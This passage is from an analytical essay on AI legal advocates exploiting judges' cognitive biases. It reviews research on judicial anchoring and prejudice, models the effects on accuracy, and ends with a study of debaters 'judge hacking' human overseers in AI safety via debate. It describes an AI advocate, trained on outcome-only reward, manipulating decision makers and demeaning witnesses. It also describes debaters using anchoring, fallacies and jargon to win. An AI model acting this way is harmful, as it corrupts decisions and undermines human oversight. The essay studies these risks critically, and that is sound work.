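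A defender of the advocate's role can answer that it changes what other people expect. A judge knows that a demand from the worker's side is partisan, so the demand hardly deceives her. This is a good answer to a charge of lying but a weaker one to a charge of exploiting a bias, because the number demanded can influence her judgment even when she knows where it came from.

### What good lawyers already do

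Human lawyers exploit biases all the time, and law schools help to teach them how. *Harmonizing Legal Ethics Rules with Advocacy Norms* (Ciolino, 2023) collects examples. The celebrated American trial lawyer Clarence Darrow is said to have put a wire through his cigar so that the ash never fell, and the jurors watched it instead of listening to his opponent. Some lawyers wheel in boxes of paper to make their evidence look overwhelming. One made sure to be seen with the newspaper that the jury's foreperson read. A trial manual that Ciolino quotes recommends appealing to the "biases, prejudices, preferences, and leanings" of whoever decides the case. *The Power of Priming in Legal Advocacy* (Stanchi, 2010) shows lawyers how to write briefs using research on priming, the effect of an early cue on how readers take in what follows.

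If all this is normal, forbidding it to an AI advocate may seem to hold a machine to a standard that nobody applies to people. But the manual's phrase covers all four moves in the warehouse case, and much of what skilled lawyers do is the unobjectionable kind of tailoring, such as leading with a textual argument before a judge who likes such arguments. Lawyers may therefore study their judges without needing to exploit the judges' errors.

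Ciolino thinks the rules already prohibit most appeals to emotion and personal credibility, but that almost nobody enforces them. He would replace the flat prohibitions with a ban on techniques that are objectively unreasonable. His main complaint is the gap between the rules and their enforcement, which is a good reason to change the rules but doesn't show that the tactics are harmless.

A related defence is that influence is unavoidable, because somebody has to speak first and any figure a lawyer names may act as an anchor. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised 2026) answers a similar defence of "nudges", small changes in how a choice is presented. In its example, Jones can't avoid bumping into other passengers on a crowded subway car, but that doesn't entitle him to bump a rival candidate out of the door to make the rival late for a job interview.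 Similarly, the worker's advocate must name some figure, but this doesn't justify choosing $900,000 for its anchoring effect.

Enforcement is a more serious difficulty. Colorado Lawyer's *Debiasing the Law* discusses the rhyme-as-reason effect, in which a rhyming claim seems more believable, and suggests that it might be unrealistic to expect lawyers to avoid persuasive phrasing. This is surely right for humans, since nobody can separate a lawyer's charm from the rest of the performance. An AI developer, however, decides what goes into a profile and what earns a reward, and can change both for every copy of the system at once. We tolerate these tactics in humans partly because we can do little about them, and that reason applies less to AI.

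### When influence becomes manipulation

Critics of these tactics usually call them manipulation, but philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. In an influential account, *Online Manipulation* (2019), Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum define it as hidden influence that the target is unaware of and could not easily become aware of. One of their opening examples is Facebook letting advertisers reach teenagers at moments when they feel "worthless". Their *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019) specifies that online manipulation works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how people make decisions.

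That last condition separates the $900,000 demand from the one-page chronology, because a judge's preference for short documents is not a weakness in judgment. A test of awareness alone could not separate them. Nagging and guilt trips are harder for this account to explain, because most people call them manipulative even though their targets usually notice them.

Other philosophers treat manipulation as a kind of trickery. Claudia Mills, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, wrote that a manipulator offers bad reasons disguised as good ones and is interested in reasons only as "causal levers". Robert Noggle's "mistake account" is broader. He considers an influence manipulative if it works by getting someone to make a mistake, which may be a false belief, an unsuitable emotion or a failure to act on one's own better judgment. The judge makes a mistake in this sense if a number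 she heard leads her to award $300,000 on a record that supports $200,000, but not if she follows a complete and accurate chronology.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also describes manipulation as a form of trickery that fails to respect people's capacity for reflective choice. In the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), he demonstrated it by telling his interviewer that he had two children and two dogs and would be sad if people disliked his book on manipulation. His sadness has no bearing on whether the book is good. The worker's testimony about his daughter's coat may stir just as much feeling, but it is relevant to the award.

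Sunstein's earlier test, in *Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (2016), was whether an influence "sufficiently" engages reflection, which allows for degrees. He listed the objections that manipulation fails to respect people's autonomy, insults their dignity, and may lead them to choose what is good for the manipulator rather than for themselves. The last objection takes a different form in court. If an advocate manipulates a judge into a larger award, the judge loses nothing, and the employer pays even though it may never have made a mistake.

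For this reason, the judge's autonomy may not be the main thing at stake. The philosopher Sophie Gibert argues that manipulation is wrong only when it infringes some independent right. In the warehouse case, it may infringe two such rights. The employer has a claim to a decision based on the evidence, and the supervisor has a claim that nobody discount his testimony because of how he speaks. In a negotiation, by contrast, the person whose judgment the advocate distorts also bears the loss, or works for the organisation that does.

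The philosopher Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation isn't typically bad, because people constantly use non-rational influence to calm each other's insecurities and get past awkward moments. That seems true at a dinner party, but when an advocate manipulates a decision maker, the other side can lose as a result. A better defence is that the usual objection to manipulation doesn't apply in some activities, such as games. A football player may fool a defender with a feint, and two experienced negotiators may accept bluffing on similar terms. But a judge is more like a referee than an opposing player, and football players aren't allowed to deceive the referee by diving to win a penalty.

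### Would decisions become less accurate?

Another objection is that exploiting a bias conflicts with the purpose of a trial. Ciolino says that a trial should ideally be decided by applying law to evidence, without influences from outside the case. He cites a federal court in New Jersey that ordered a new trial in 1991 because the jury had decided "with its viscera, not its reasoning". Someone who favors allowing these tactics might reply that the two sides' tactics cancel out, so the right side wins about as often as it would without them. A simple model shows when this is true.

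Suppose the side that deserves to win does so 70% of the time when nobody exploits a bias. The log-odds of a probability p are ln(p / (1 − p)), so here they are ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85. Suppose also that a tactic moves the log-odds by 0.5 toward the side that uses it. The 70% and the 0.5 are illustrative.

| Who uses the tactic | Log-odds for the deserving side | Chance that the deserving side wins |
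|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 0.85 | 70% |
| Only the deserving side | 1.35 | 79% |
| Only the undeserving side | 0.35 | 59% |
| Both sides | 0.85 | 70% |

If one side uses the tactic in every case, and that side is equally likely to be the deserving or the undeserving one, the court decides for the right side about 69% of the time. The loss in accuracy is small because the tactic corrects nearly as many errors as it causes.

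The average does not show who gains, though. Suppose an insurer's AI advocate uses the tactic in 1,000 disputed claims against claimants who do not use it, and half of the claimants deserve to win. The insurer would win 500 claims without the tactic and about 604 with it, while the number of correct decisions would fall only from 700 to 690. Of the 104 claimants who would lose because of the tactic, about 57 deserved to win. An audit that measured only accuracy would find a drop of one percentage point and could easily miss the shift in wins from claimants to the insurer.

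Accuracy falls further if advocates with weak cases use the tactic more often. If the undeserving side is the one using it in three-quarters of cases, the deserving side wins about 64% of the time. If the undeserving side is always the one using it, that falls to 59%. There is some reason to expect advocates with weak cases to use it more, since those with good evidence can spend their time on that evidence and may not want to risk their credibility. An undeserving side also gains slightly more from being the only one to use the tactic. Its chance of winning rises by 11 points, from 30% to 41%, compared with 9 points for a deserving side.

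The complaint that a ban would disarm one side is a good argument against restricting only one side, but a poor one against a rule that binds both. In the model, an advocate does better by using the tactic whatever its opponent does. A deserving party that refuses while its opponent goes ahead drops from 70% to 59%, which is a lot to ask of a client for the sake of someone else's principles. But when both sides use the tactic, the deserving party is back at 70%, the same as if neither had used it.

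Real tactics may not cancel as neatly as they do in the table. The judge might hear one anchor first, or be more susceptible to one side's tactic. If a random push of 0.5 remains when both sides use their tactics, accuracy is again about 69%. The model also doesn't measure the quality of the reasons for a decision. A losing employer can dispute a judge's reading of the medical notes, but has no way to dispute an award that is higher because someone mentioned a large number.

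### What changes when the advocate is an AI system

A human lawyer may appear before the same judge a few dozen times in a career, and the judge gets to know the lawyer too. One AI system could draft arguments for thousands of cases before her, under the names of many firms and unrepresented people. It could find a weakness too small for any single lawyer to notice and then use it every time. Different lawyers use different tricks, and some of the resulting errors presumably cancel out across cases. If most of the AI advocates she deals with learned the same trick from the same data, her errors will be in the same direction.

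Studying a judge closely used to take a lawyer's time or a consultant's fee, which restricted it to cases with enough money at stake. Once a profile exists, using it in another small claim costs almost nothing. This would be welcome if the advocate used only the judge's legal outlook and working preferences, because clearer filings help the judge. But the low cost also makes it worthwhile to exploit the judge's biases in disputes over a few hundred dollars.

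An AI advocate also lacks some of the restraints on human lawyers. A lawyer can feel ashamed of drawing out a witness's accent, or fear losing a licence or a reputation, though Ciolino's examples show that these restraints are unreliable. Training could give an AI system similar inhibitions, but a reward based only on outcomes does not include them, and may weaken them if they make the system win less often.

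If manipulation requires an intention to mislead, it is unclear whether a system trained with an outcome-only reward can manipulate anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several possible answers, including that manipulation requires no state of mind and that it can be traced to a designer who took too little care. Michael Klenk, a philosopher of technology, defines manipulation as influence exerted without regard to whether it reveals genuine reasons to the target. His definition fits this case well, because an outcome-only reward does not depend on how the decision maker's beliefs changed. It also places responsibility on the developer, who could have acted differently.

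The best argument for AI advocates is that they could give ordinary people help that only the rich have had. The freelancer who recovered her fees and the teacher who won his employment case may be early examples. But most of this help is finding the right law, organising the evidence and meeting deadlines, none of which requires exploiting a bias. In the model, giving the tactic to everyone leaves the deserving side's chance of winning at 70%. Helping deserving people present their evidence properly should raise that chance.

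The argument for exploiting a bias is harder to answer when a poor claimant's AI advocate follows a strict rule against it and the other side's expensive human lawyer does not. The advocate can still tell the judge that the lawyer's figure has no basis in the record, and offer one that does. If this halved the effect of the tactic, a deserving claimant would win about 65% of the time, compared with 59% under the full effect and 70% without it. A rule that applied only to AI would therefore leave some of the people it was meant to help at a disadvantage to their opponents. This strengthens the case for applying the same limits to human lawyers, at least where a court can enforce them.

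### Using one bias to offset another

The arguments against exploitation are hardest to accept when the judge is already biased against the client. In a variant of the warehouse case, the worker is the one with the foreign accent. The judge gives too little credit to the worker's account of the pain and would award $100,000 on a record that supports $200,000. The worker's advocate predicts that opening with $900,000 will add about $100,000 to the award. If it is right, the employer would pay the $200,000 it owes, which is what a fair judge would have awarded.

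Freedman's elderly witness is a similar case. The jurors were about to convict an innocent man because of a mistaken identification, and his lawyer used a second error to counteract it. Manipulation can also be one of the few tools that people without power have. The philosopher Patricia Greenspan notes that people have often recommended it to women in societies where women could not pursue their aims openly. The judge's prejudice has already corrupted her reasoning, so it would be odd to tell the worker that he must accept half his award to keep that reasoning free of his influence.

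One reply, from the philosopher Massimo Renzo, is that getting someone to do the right thing for the wrong reason is manipulation. The judge would reach $200,000 through two errors and learn nothing about either. That makes the tactic regrettable but doesn't show that it is wrong overall. In a comparable example from the Stanford entry, a man manipulates a woman into keeping her resolution to leave an abusive partner. He seems justified, though it would have been better to help her honestly.

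The worker's advocate often has an honest alternative. It can rely less on his spoken testimony and more on the medical notes, or call a colleague who watched him struggle with the boxes. It can also submit his account in writing, if the court allows this. These moves also respond to the judge's prejudice, but they reduce its influence instead of adding another error. The advocate can also tell the human lawyer what the profile indicates, and the lawyer can then consider asking the judge to step aside. That request is risky. It means accusing a judge of prejudice based on statistics, and if she refuses, the worker still has to appear before her.

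When such alternatives fail, the case for using the tactic depends largely on how well the advocate knows the size of the prejudice. Suppose that, in the model, the prejudice takes 0.5 off the client's log-odds and the tactic adds 0.5 back. A deserving client's chance of winning rises from 59% back to 70%, and an undeserving client's from 21% back to 30%, which are the chances a fair judge would give them. If the profile is wrong and the judge has no such prejudice, the undeserving client wins 41% of the time instead of 30%, at the expense of an opponent who did nothing wrong. This mistake is easy to make because most litigants who are losing can persuade themselves that the judge is against them.

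A human lawyer with strong evidence of prejudice and no other remedy could therefore reasonably defend the high demand. The argument is much weaker as a general permission for AI advocates, which would estimate prejudices from past decisions and act on those estimates in thousands of hearings. A system that earns more reward for a larger award would also have no incentive to stop at $200,000. The judge would never learn that anyone had detected a pattern, so the next witness with an accent would face the same prejudice, perhaps without an advocate to offset it.

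## Which biases judges and other reviewers have been shown to have

Psychologists and law professors have tested judges for more than 25 years and have good evidence that judges as a group make some of the same systematic errors as other people. They know much less about how these errors vary from judge to judge, which is what an advocate would want to learn from a judge's profile.

### Experiments on American judges

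Much of the American work comes from the law professors Chris Guthrie and Jeffrey Rachlinski and the federal magistrate judge Andrew Wistrich. At judicial conferences, they hand out short hypothetical cases in two versions that differ in one detail, and each judge gets one version at random. If the two groups of judges decide differently on average, the cause is either that detail or chance.

Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich (2001), in *Inside the Judicial Mind*, tested 167 federal magistrate judges for five kinds of error, including anchoring, and found all five. In one case the judges had to set damages for a serious injury. Some first ruled on a motion to dismiss the case for being worth less than $75,000, the minimum for a federal court. All but two of these judges saw that the motion had no merit. Even so, the 50 judges who ruled on it awarded an average of $882,000, while the 66 who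 never saw it awarded an average of $1,249,000.

*Blinking on the Bench* (Guthrie, Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2007) describes a later experiment that is closer to the warehouse worker's $900,000 demand. Judges were asked to award damages to a schoolteacher who had lost his right arm after a delivery truck hit his car. One group of 37 judges learned that his lawyer had wanted "a significant monetary payment" in failed settlement talks, while another 38 learned that the lawyer had demanded $10 million. The average award was $808,000 in the first group and $2,210,000 in the second. The median rose much less, from $700,000 to $1 million, so a minority of very large awards accounts for much of the difference in averages.

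Judges also misread statistics. In another problem, a barrel fell from a warehouse hoist and hit a passer-by. Workers secured barrels negligently once in 1,000 times. A negligently secured barrel broke loose 90% of the time, and a properly secured one 1% of the time. The chance that negligence caused the accident is therefore

(0.001 × 0.9) / (0.001 × 0.9 + 0.999 × 0.01) ≈ 8.3%

About 40% of the judges chose the correct range, 0–25%. About as many chose 76–100%, presumably because they mistook the 90% for the answer. An advocate for the injured person could exploit this error by repeating the true 90% figure. The judges did better than doctors, fewer than 20% of whom solved a nearly identical medical problem.

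The third error is hindsight bias, the tendency to think that whatever happened was predictable. Judges read about a penalty that a trial court had imposed on a prisoner. Different groups were told different outcomes of the appeal, and the judges then said which of three outcomes had been most likely. Each group favoured the outcome it had been told about more than the other groups did. Of the judges told that the appeal court had upheld the penalty, 81.5% called that outcome the most likely, compared with 27.8% of those told that the court had cancelled it.

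But hindsight had no detectable effect when the judges decided whether the police had grounds to search a car. About 24% of those who did not know what the search would uncover found sufficient grounds, compared with about 28% of those who knew it had uncovered drugs and a murder weapon. Guthrie and colleagues suggest that the detailed law on searches made the judges reason more carefully. Judges have no comparably detailed rules for valuing an injury such as a crushed hand.

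The evidence on prejudice is less clear. In a 2009 study, Rachlinski, Wistrich, Guthrie and Sheri Lynn Johnson gave 133 judges a test of automatic racial associations and then asked them to decide hypothetical cases. Most of the white judges more readily associated good words with white faces than with Black faces, but the judges did not clearly treat Black defendants worse overall. Shiri Lev-Ari and Boaz Keysar reported in 2010 that lay people found trivia statements less believable when they were read in a foreign accent, but some later attempts to replicate the result failed. This is weak evidence that judges in general discount accented witnesses, and even weaker evidence that a particular judge does.

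### Anchored sentences in Germany

The psychologists Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack studied German judges and prosecutors. In one of the early experiments, a prosecutor demanded either 34 or 12 months in prison for the same crime. *The Impact of Cognitive Biases on Professionals’ Decision-Making*, a review of research on four professions, reports that sentences averaged 24.4 months after the higher demand and 17.6 months after the lower one. Judges also moved toward the demand when it came from a first-year computer science student.

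*Playing dice with criminal sentences* (2006) tested the effect of sentencing demands that participants knew were random. *Blind or Biased?* (Englich, 2006) describes the procedure. Practising judges and prosecutors, with an average of 13 years of experience, read about a woman caught shoplifting for the twelfth time. They then saw a demand for three or nine months on probation, clearly labelled as randomly generated. They said whether it was too low, too high or about right, and chose a sentence. Those who saw the nine-month demand gave longer sentences.

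In the next experiment, the participants produced the number themselves by throwing dice that the researchers had loaded to give a three or a nine. The average sentence was about five months after a three and eight months after a nine, although 79% of the participants said the number was irrelevant to their decision. The participants were junior lawyers, though popular accounts often describe them as experienced judges.

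These experiments had 39 and 52 participants, which is few for such a surprising claim. Mussweiler and Englich also reported that numbers flashed too briefly to notice could act as anchors, but *Evidence against subliminal anchoring* (Röseler, Schütz and colleagues, 2021) reports two failed attempts to reproduce this kind of effect. Those failures do not refute the experiments with visible numbers. *Anchoring’s Absurd Influence on Judging* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2026), a much larger study, found an effect similar to the one with dice, in which a street address influenced the numerical judgments of 563 judges.

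In real court files, sentences are also close to what prosecutors requested. This is weaker evidence of bias than it seems, because prosecutors request harsher sentences for worse crimes, and an unbiased judge would impose them too.

### How large the anchoring effect is

In *Anchoring Effect in Legal Decision-Making*, Bystranowski, Janik and colleagues pooled 29 studies with 8,549 participants, about a quarter of them lawyers, judges or law students. They measured effects by Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread within a group. The effect was 0.58 in comparisons of an anchor with no anchor, and 0.91 in comparisons of a high anchor with a low one.

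If the results are roughly bell-shaped, a d of 0.58 means that about 66% of the time, a randomly chosen decision maker who heard the high anchor would give a larger figure than one who heard no anchor. If the anchor had no effect, that share would be 50%.

The true effect is probably smaller. Bystranowski and colleagues found signs that studies that found no effect had gone unpublished. *Law and psychology must think critically about effect sizes* points to evidence that small studies without a pre-registered plan report effects about twice as large as those in big pre-registered replications. If that held here, d would be about 0.29 and the 66% would fall to 58%. However, *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis of 2,601 effects from many fields, found that anchoring remained large after a correction for extensive publication bias. It also found weaker or absent effects for random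 numbers, so a lawyer's demand is probably a stronger anchor than a dice roll.

Some researchers expected an absurd demand to backfire by making the lawyer less credible. Bystranowski and colleagues cite work for and against this view, including studies in which awards kept rising even as demands became extremely high. A cautious lawyer might still worry about losing credibility in later cases before the same judge.

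Researchers also disagree about how anchors work, and neither of two proposed accounts explains all the results. On one account, the judge briefly considers whether $900,000 could be right, which brings to mind the facts that would support it, such as the surgery and the sleepless nights. Those facts then weigh more when she chooses her own figure. On the other account, $300,000 seems modest next to $900,000, even though her view of the injury has not changed.

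Anchoring also grows as people become less sure of the right answer. *Noise Increases Anchoring Effects* reports this from 11 pre-registered experiments with 3,552 adults, whose tasks included pricing hotels and counting dots. If the same holds in court, anchors should have an especially strong effect on awards for pain and suffering, since the judges in the schoolteacher's case disagreed widely even without one. A quarter of them awarded $325,000 or less, and another quarter awarded $1 million or more.

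### Decisions in real courts

Hypothetical cases cost nobody anything, so it helps to examine real rulings too. American asylum cases suit this because many courts assign them to judges more or less at random. Jaya Ramji-Nogales, Andrew Schoenholtz and Philip Schrag analysed such decisions in *Refugee Roulette* (2007). In Miami, a Colombian applicant had a 5% chance of asylum before one judge and an 88% chance before another in the same building. Chance and differences between cases cannot plausibly explain a gap of that size. But the gap does not reveal which judge was wrong, or whether either made a cognitive error. The two may have held different views about credibility or about what counts as persecution. (A similar comparison of French asylum judges came before a French ban on profiling them.)

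Daniel Chen, Tobias Moskowitz and Kelly Shue (2016) studied the order of American asylum decisions and found that judges who had just granted asylum were up to 3.3 percentage points more likely to refuse the next applicant. They attribute this to the gambler's fallacy, the belief that chance should even out over a short run, which makes several deserving applicants in a row seem suspicious. The effect was stronger among less experienced judges and those with moderate grant rates.

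Unlike the asylum judges, who moved away from their last decision, judges in Chicago's criminal courts moved toward it. Srinivasan (2023), in *Judicial Scarring*, found that Cook County judges gave 13% longer sentences after sentencing someone for first-degree murder. The increase was twice as large for defendants who resembled the murderer in race and severity of the charge. An advocate who knew only that judges react to the previous case could therefore not predict which way a new judge would lean.

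The best-known field study of judges, and the most disputed, is by Shai Danziger, Jonathan Levav and Liora Avnaim-Pesso (2011). They examined 1,112 rulings by eight Israeli judges, mostly on parole. The share of favourable rulings started at about 65%, fell almost to zero by the end of a session, and returned to about 65% after a food break. The researchers suggested that tired judges choose the easier option of leaving the prisoner where he is.

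This explanation holds only if the order of cases is unrelated to their strength. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard replied in the same year that the two are related. They collected further data and interviewed lawyers, a judge and officials. They learned that the board tried to finish all the cases from one prison before taking a break, and that prisoners without lawyers usually came last within each group. Those prisoners won about 15% of the time, compared with 35% for prisoners with lawyers. The success rate would therefore fall before each break even if no judge got tired. They also objected that the original study had counted postponed cases as refusals.

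Danziger and his co-authors answered that the pattern remained after they controlled for legal representation. A drop from 35% to 15% is also much smaller than a drop from 65% to almost nothing. Andreas Glöckner (2016) suggested another cause. Favourable rulings took about seven minutes and unfavourable ones about five. If a judge avoids starting a long case just before a break, the last cases of a session will mostly be quick refusals. His simulations showed that this could produce a considerable part of the drop. He concluded that the study overstated the effect of fatigue, though a smaller effect remains possible. An advocate that sought a hearing straight after lunch might gain nothing.

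The order of evidence within a single case matters too, though *Case Order Effects in Legal Decision-Making* describes mixed results on whether the first or the last item has more influence. It also cites experiments by Nancy Pennington and Reid Hastie in which people found evidence more persuasive in chronological order than in random order. The warehouse worker's one-page chronology may therefore make the case more persuasive, besides saving the judge time.

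### Grant panels and insurance staff

Reviewers of research grants often disagree about the same application. Stephen Cole, Jonathan Cole and Gary Simon (1981) had a second set of reviewers rate 150 proposals that had been submitted to the US National Science Foundation. The new ratings would have reversed about a quarter of the funding decisions. Since roughly half the proposals received money, tossing a coin would have reversed about half. Elizabeth Pier and colleagues (2018) had 43 reviewers rate 25 applications to the National Institutes of Health, and found that two ratings of the same application were no more alike than two ratings of different ones. But all 25 had eventually won funding, and reviewers would presumably agree more about a mixture of good and hopeless applications.

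Prestige has a more consistent effect, at least in reviews of papers. Jürgen Huber and colleagues (2022) asked hundreds of researchers to review the same finance manuscript, which a Nobel laureate had written with a little-known colleague. When reviewers saw only the colleague's name, 65% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 23% when they saw only the laureate's. An AI advocate writing a grant application could exploit this by mentioning a famous collaborator early and repeatedly, although a collaborator's skill is also a legitimate reason to fund a project.

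Other suspected biases have been harder to find. Patrick Forscher and colleagues (2019) changed the names on 48 NIH grant applications to suggest applicants of different races and sexes, and had 412 scientists review them. They found little or no bias in the initial scores.

The most relevant evidence on insurance comes from *Noise* (2021), in which Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein describe an insurance company's internal test. Claims adjusters independently valued the same claims, and the figures from a typical pair differed by 43% of the pair's average. The company's executives had expected about 10%. In public disability insurance, Nicole Maestas, Kathleen Mullen and Alexander Strand (2013) estimated that the outcome for about 23% of American applicants depended on which examiner they got. Both findings show disagreement but do not establish what sways a particular adjuster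 or examiner, and few experiments have tested that directly.

### From an average bias to one judge's profile

An experiment that gives each judge one version of a case can show how much an anchor changes the average award. As Guthrie and colleagues point out, it cannot show which judges the anchor influenced. If an anchor adds 25% to the average award, it might add 25% for every judge, or 50% for half of them and nothing for the rest. A profile of the judge would help an advocate decide when to use the anchor if its effect varies between judges, but not if it is the same for all of them.

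Psychologists have so far mostly failed to measure who is more susceptible to anchoring. Weber and Röseler (2025), in *Testing the Reliability of Anchoring Susceptibility Scores*, asked 78 lay people to estimate quantities such as the height of a mountain after seeing a high or a low number. These anchors shifted estimates on 14 of the 17 usable questions. The researchers then scored each person's susceptibility in four ways and checked whether people who were more susceptible on some questions were also more susceptible on others. On a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (perfect consistency), the best method scored 0.15 and the other three scored 0. Röseler, Weber and colleagues, in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, found very low reliability for most tasks across more than 50,000 estimates.

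Judges may still differ in how susceptible they are. Weber and Röseler's questions ranged from rivers to car prices, and differences in participants' knowledge could have hidden a real trait. But a company that claims to know how susceptible a judge is must measure this from messy real cases, when psychologists cannot yet measure it well in controlled ones.

The warehouse advocate hardly needs that entry in its profile of the judge. If judges on average move toward anchors, the advocate can open with $900,000 before every judge, so a ban on judge profiles would not prevent this kind of exploitation.

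A judge's general leanings are much easier to measure, provided there are enough rulings. The Miami asylum judges had such different grant rates that a profile could hardly miss it. Many entries in a profile would rest on far less. Suppose a judge has ruled on 20 motions to exclude an expert witness and has granted 12, or 60%. If her rulings are like independent draws with a fixed chance of a grant, the standard Wilson formula gives a 95% interval for that chance:

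(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is 0.6, n is 20 and z is 1.96. The interval runs from about 39% to 78%, so she may be rather hostile to such motions or very receptive to them. The interval narrows slowly as the number of rulings grows.

| Motions decided | Motions granted | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39% to 78% |
| 100 | 60 | 50% to 69% |
| 500 | 300 | 56% to 64% |

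A careful analyst would also use what is known about other judges. If grant rates across the court average 50%, and judges' true rates typically differ from that by about 10 points, the best estimate of this judge's true rate is between 54% and 55%, and the rest of the gap between the court average and her observed 60% is probably luck.

The problem gets worse when someone searches many judges for unusual ones. If 50 judges each grant half of such motions in the long run, then after 20 motions each, about six will have granted at least 70% or at most 30%. A profile that listed those six as lenient or strict would be wrong, because their rates differ from the others' only by chance.

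Prejudices are even harder to detect, because the analyst has to compare two kinds of case. Suppose 20 of the judge's past cases each depended on whether she believed one witness, and half of these witnesses had a foreign accent. She believed four of the ten with an accent and eight of the ten without. Even if the accent made no difference to her, and she believed 12 of the 20 for other reasons, a gap at least this large would arise by chance about 17% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of 10 percentage points, an analyst would need nearly 400 cases of each kind. Even with that many cases, the witnesses with accents might have differed from the others in other ways, and transcripts rarely record accents.

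An AI advocate rewarded for winning could still act on such a pattern. It would sometimes try to exploit a prejudice the judge does not have, which would demean the witness without helping the advocate's principal.

### What reduces these biases

Warnings against anchoring have mostly failed. Weber and Röseler explained anchoring to their participants beforehand and asked them to resist it, but the anchors still influenced their answers. Epley and Gilovich (2006) reported in *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic* that a warning helped with starting points people generate themselves, but a later replication found evidence against this. Experience doesn't seem to help much either. In the German studies, experienced judges were as biased as junior lawyers and more certain of their answers.

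Telling people about a bias they have shown may work better. Devin Pope, Joseph Price and Justin Wolfers (2018) found that NBA referees stopped calling more fouls against players of another race after newspapers reported the bias in 2007. The referees had a specific pattern to correct and knew that the public was watching. If only an advocate's software has detected a judge's accent bias, the judge doesn't know what to correct and the public isn't watching for it.

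Thinking of reasons why the anchor is wrong has worked better. Mussweiler, Strack and Tim Pfeiffer (2000) asked German car experts to value a used car after hearing a high or a low figure. When the experts first had to give reasons against the figure, its effect shrank by about two-thirds. A judge could do the same with any demand, and the opposing lawyer could help by explaining what the demand leaves out.

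The researchers who ran the American experiments wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy that answering an anchor with another number is ineffective, because decision makers tend to focus on one of the available numbers. It is therefore doubtful that an honest advocate could halve the effect of an opponent's anchor just by naming a better-supported figure. The researchers had more hope for well-designed guidelines and for anchors that carry real information.

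Guidelines, such as the English ranges for pain and suffering, can act as anchors. *The debiasing paradox* (2026) cites work in which the US federal sentencing guidelines drew sentences toward the middle of the recommended range regardless of the facts. Englich cites experiments in which a cap on damages raised awards, presumably because people took the cap as a starting point.

Guthrie and colleagues proposed that judges write out their reasons more often and use checklists, but did not test either idea. In an experiment with Chinese judges, John Zhuang Liu (2018) found that writing out reasons reduced the influence of legally irrelevant information. It is unclear whether this would also reduce the effect of an anchor, since a judge can settle on $300,000 first and then find reasons for it in the medical notes. Structured criteria don't guarantee agreement either, since the reviewers in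 Pier's study used the NIH's standard criteria and still disagreed.

Blinding prevents a bias by removing the information that triggers it. For a computer science conference in 2017, Andrew Tomkins, Min Zhang and William Heavlin assigned four reviewers to each paper and showed the authors' names to only two of them. The reviewers who saw the names were more favourable to papers from famous authors and from top universities and companies. Richard Nakamura and colleagues (2021) removed identifying details from NIH applications. This halved the gap in scores between Black and white applicants, entirely because white applicants' scores got worse. Reviewers still identified some of the applicants.

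A court could use the same method against a prejudice about accents by having the judge read the supervisor's testimony before hearing him, or instead of hearing him. If she only read it, she would lose any legitimate evidence from his manner. Blinding her to the $900,000 demand would be harder, because someone has to tell her what the worker is asking for. The court could at least withhold the figure until after the evidence, as Georgia does in jury trials, and have her write down a provisional award before she learns it.

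## Experiments on AI-written arguments and human verdicts

The researchers who tested judges for anchoring wrote the demands and case files themselves, whereas an AI advocate writes its own arguments. More recent experiments have measured how AI-written text affects readers, nearly all of them members of the public rather than judges. The experiment closest to the question of exploiting a bias comes from research on supervising AI, in which two AI systems debate and a human picks the winner.

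### AI safety via debate

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed AI safety via debate, a way for people to supervise AI systems that have more knowledge than they do. Two AI systems argue for different answers to a question, a human decides which one won, and developers use that decision as the reward in training. The human doesn't need to be able to work out the answer alone, because each debater has an incentive to expose the other's mistakes. The proposal assumes that a true claim is easier to defend under attack than a false one.

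The human judge of such a debate is a decision maker, just as the judge in the warehouse case is. If a debater can win by exploiting the judge's biases, training will reward it for doing so. Some researchers call this "judge hacking".

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested whether familiar biases give a debater such an advantage. They used four short detective stories with known solutions. In each, one AI debater accused the real culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect. In "The Diamond Necklace", a necklace disappears during a party. The culprit wears pointed heels that mark the carpet, and the innocent suspect is a colonel who could have hidden the necklace in the large pockets of his baggy suit. The researchers told both debaters to keep to the facts of the story.

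Each debate had six turns, in which the two sides set out the facts, made their arguments and replied to each other. For every story the researchers generated one plain debate, then rewrote one side's arguments and replies to use one of four tactics:

- **Anchoring:** the debater keeps organising its argument around the facts in its own opening.
- **Fallacies:** the debater relies on a flawed form of reasoning, such as treating two explanations as the only possible ones.
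- **Jargon:** the debater uses legal or forensic-sounding terms that add no information.
- **Length:** the debater uses more words and adds one more supporting reason.

They applied each tactic to each side in two variants, which gives 4 × (1 + 4 × 2 × 2) = 68 debates. Each of 369 participants read one debate, without seeing the story, and chose the side they thought was accusing the real culprit. A correct choice earned them an extra $0.50.

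Two of the tactics are less clear-cut than their names suggest. The anchoring used no numbers, so it was quite unlike opening with a demand for $900,000. It may also be reasonable to find a longer argument a little more convincing when it adds a reason.

### The pull of a tactic

Simply counting how often people chose the side with the tactic could confuse the tactic's effect with other advantages, such as speaking first. Liu and colleagues therefore called the first speaker side A and the second side B, and gave each participant a number X, the signed predictor. X is +1 if side A used a tactic, −1 if side B used one, and 0 if neither did. They then fitted the equation

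log-odds of choosing A = α + βX

Here α measures how attractive side A is without any tactic, and β measures the effect of the tactic. β is zero if tactics make no difference and positive if they work, because people then choose A more often when A uses a tactic and less often when B does. The predictor does not depend on which side is right. Since the culprit's accuser used each tactic as often as the innocent suspect's accuser did, β measures the influence of tactics separately from the influence of the truth.

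The estimates were 0.448 for α and 0.366 for β. To express the pull in percentage points, the researchers used

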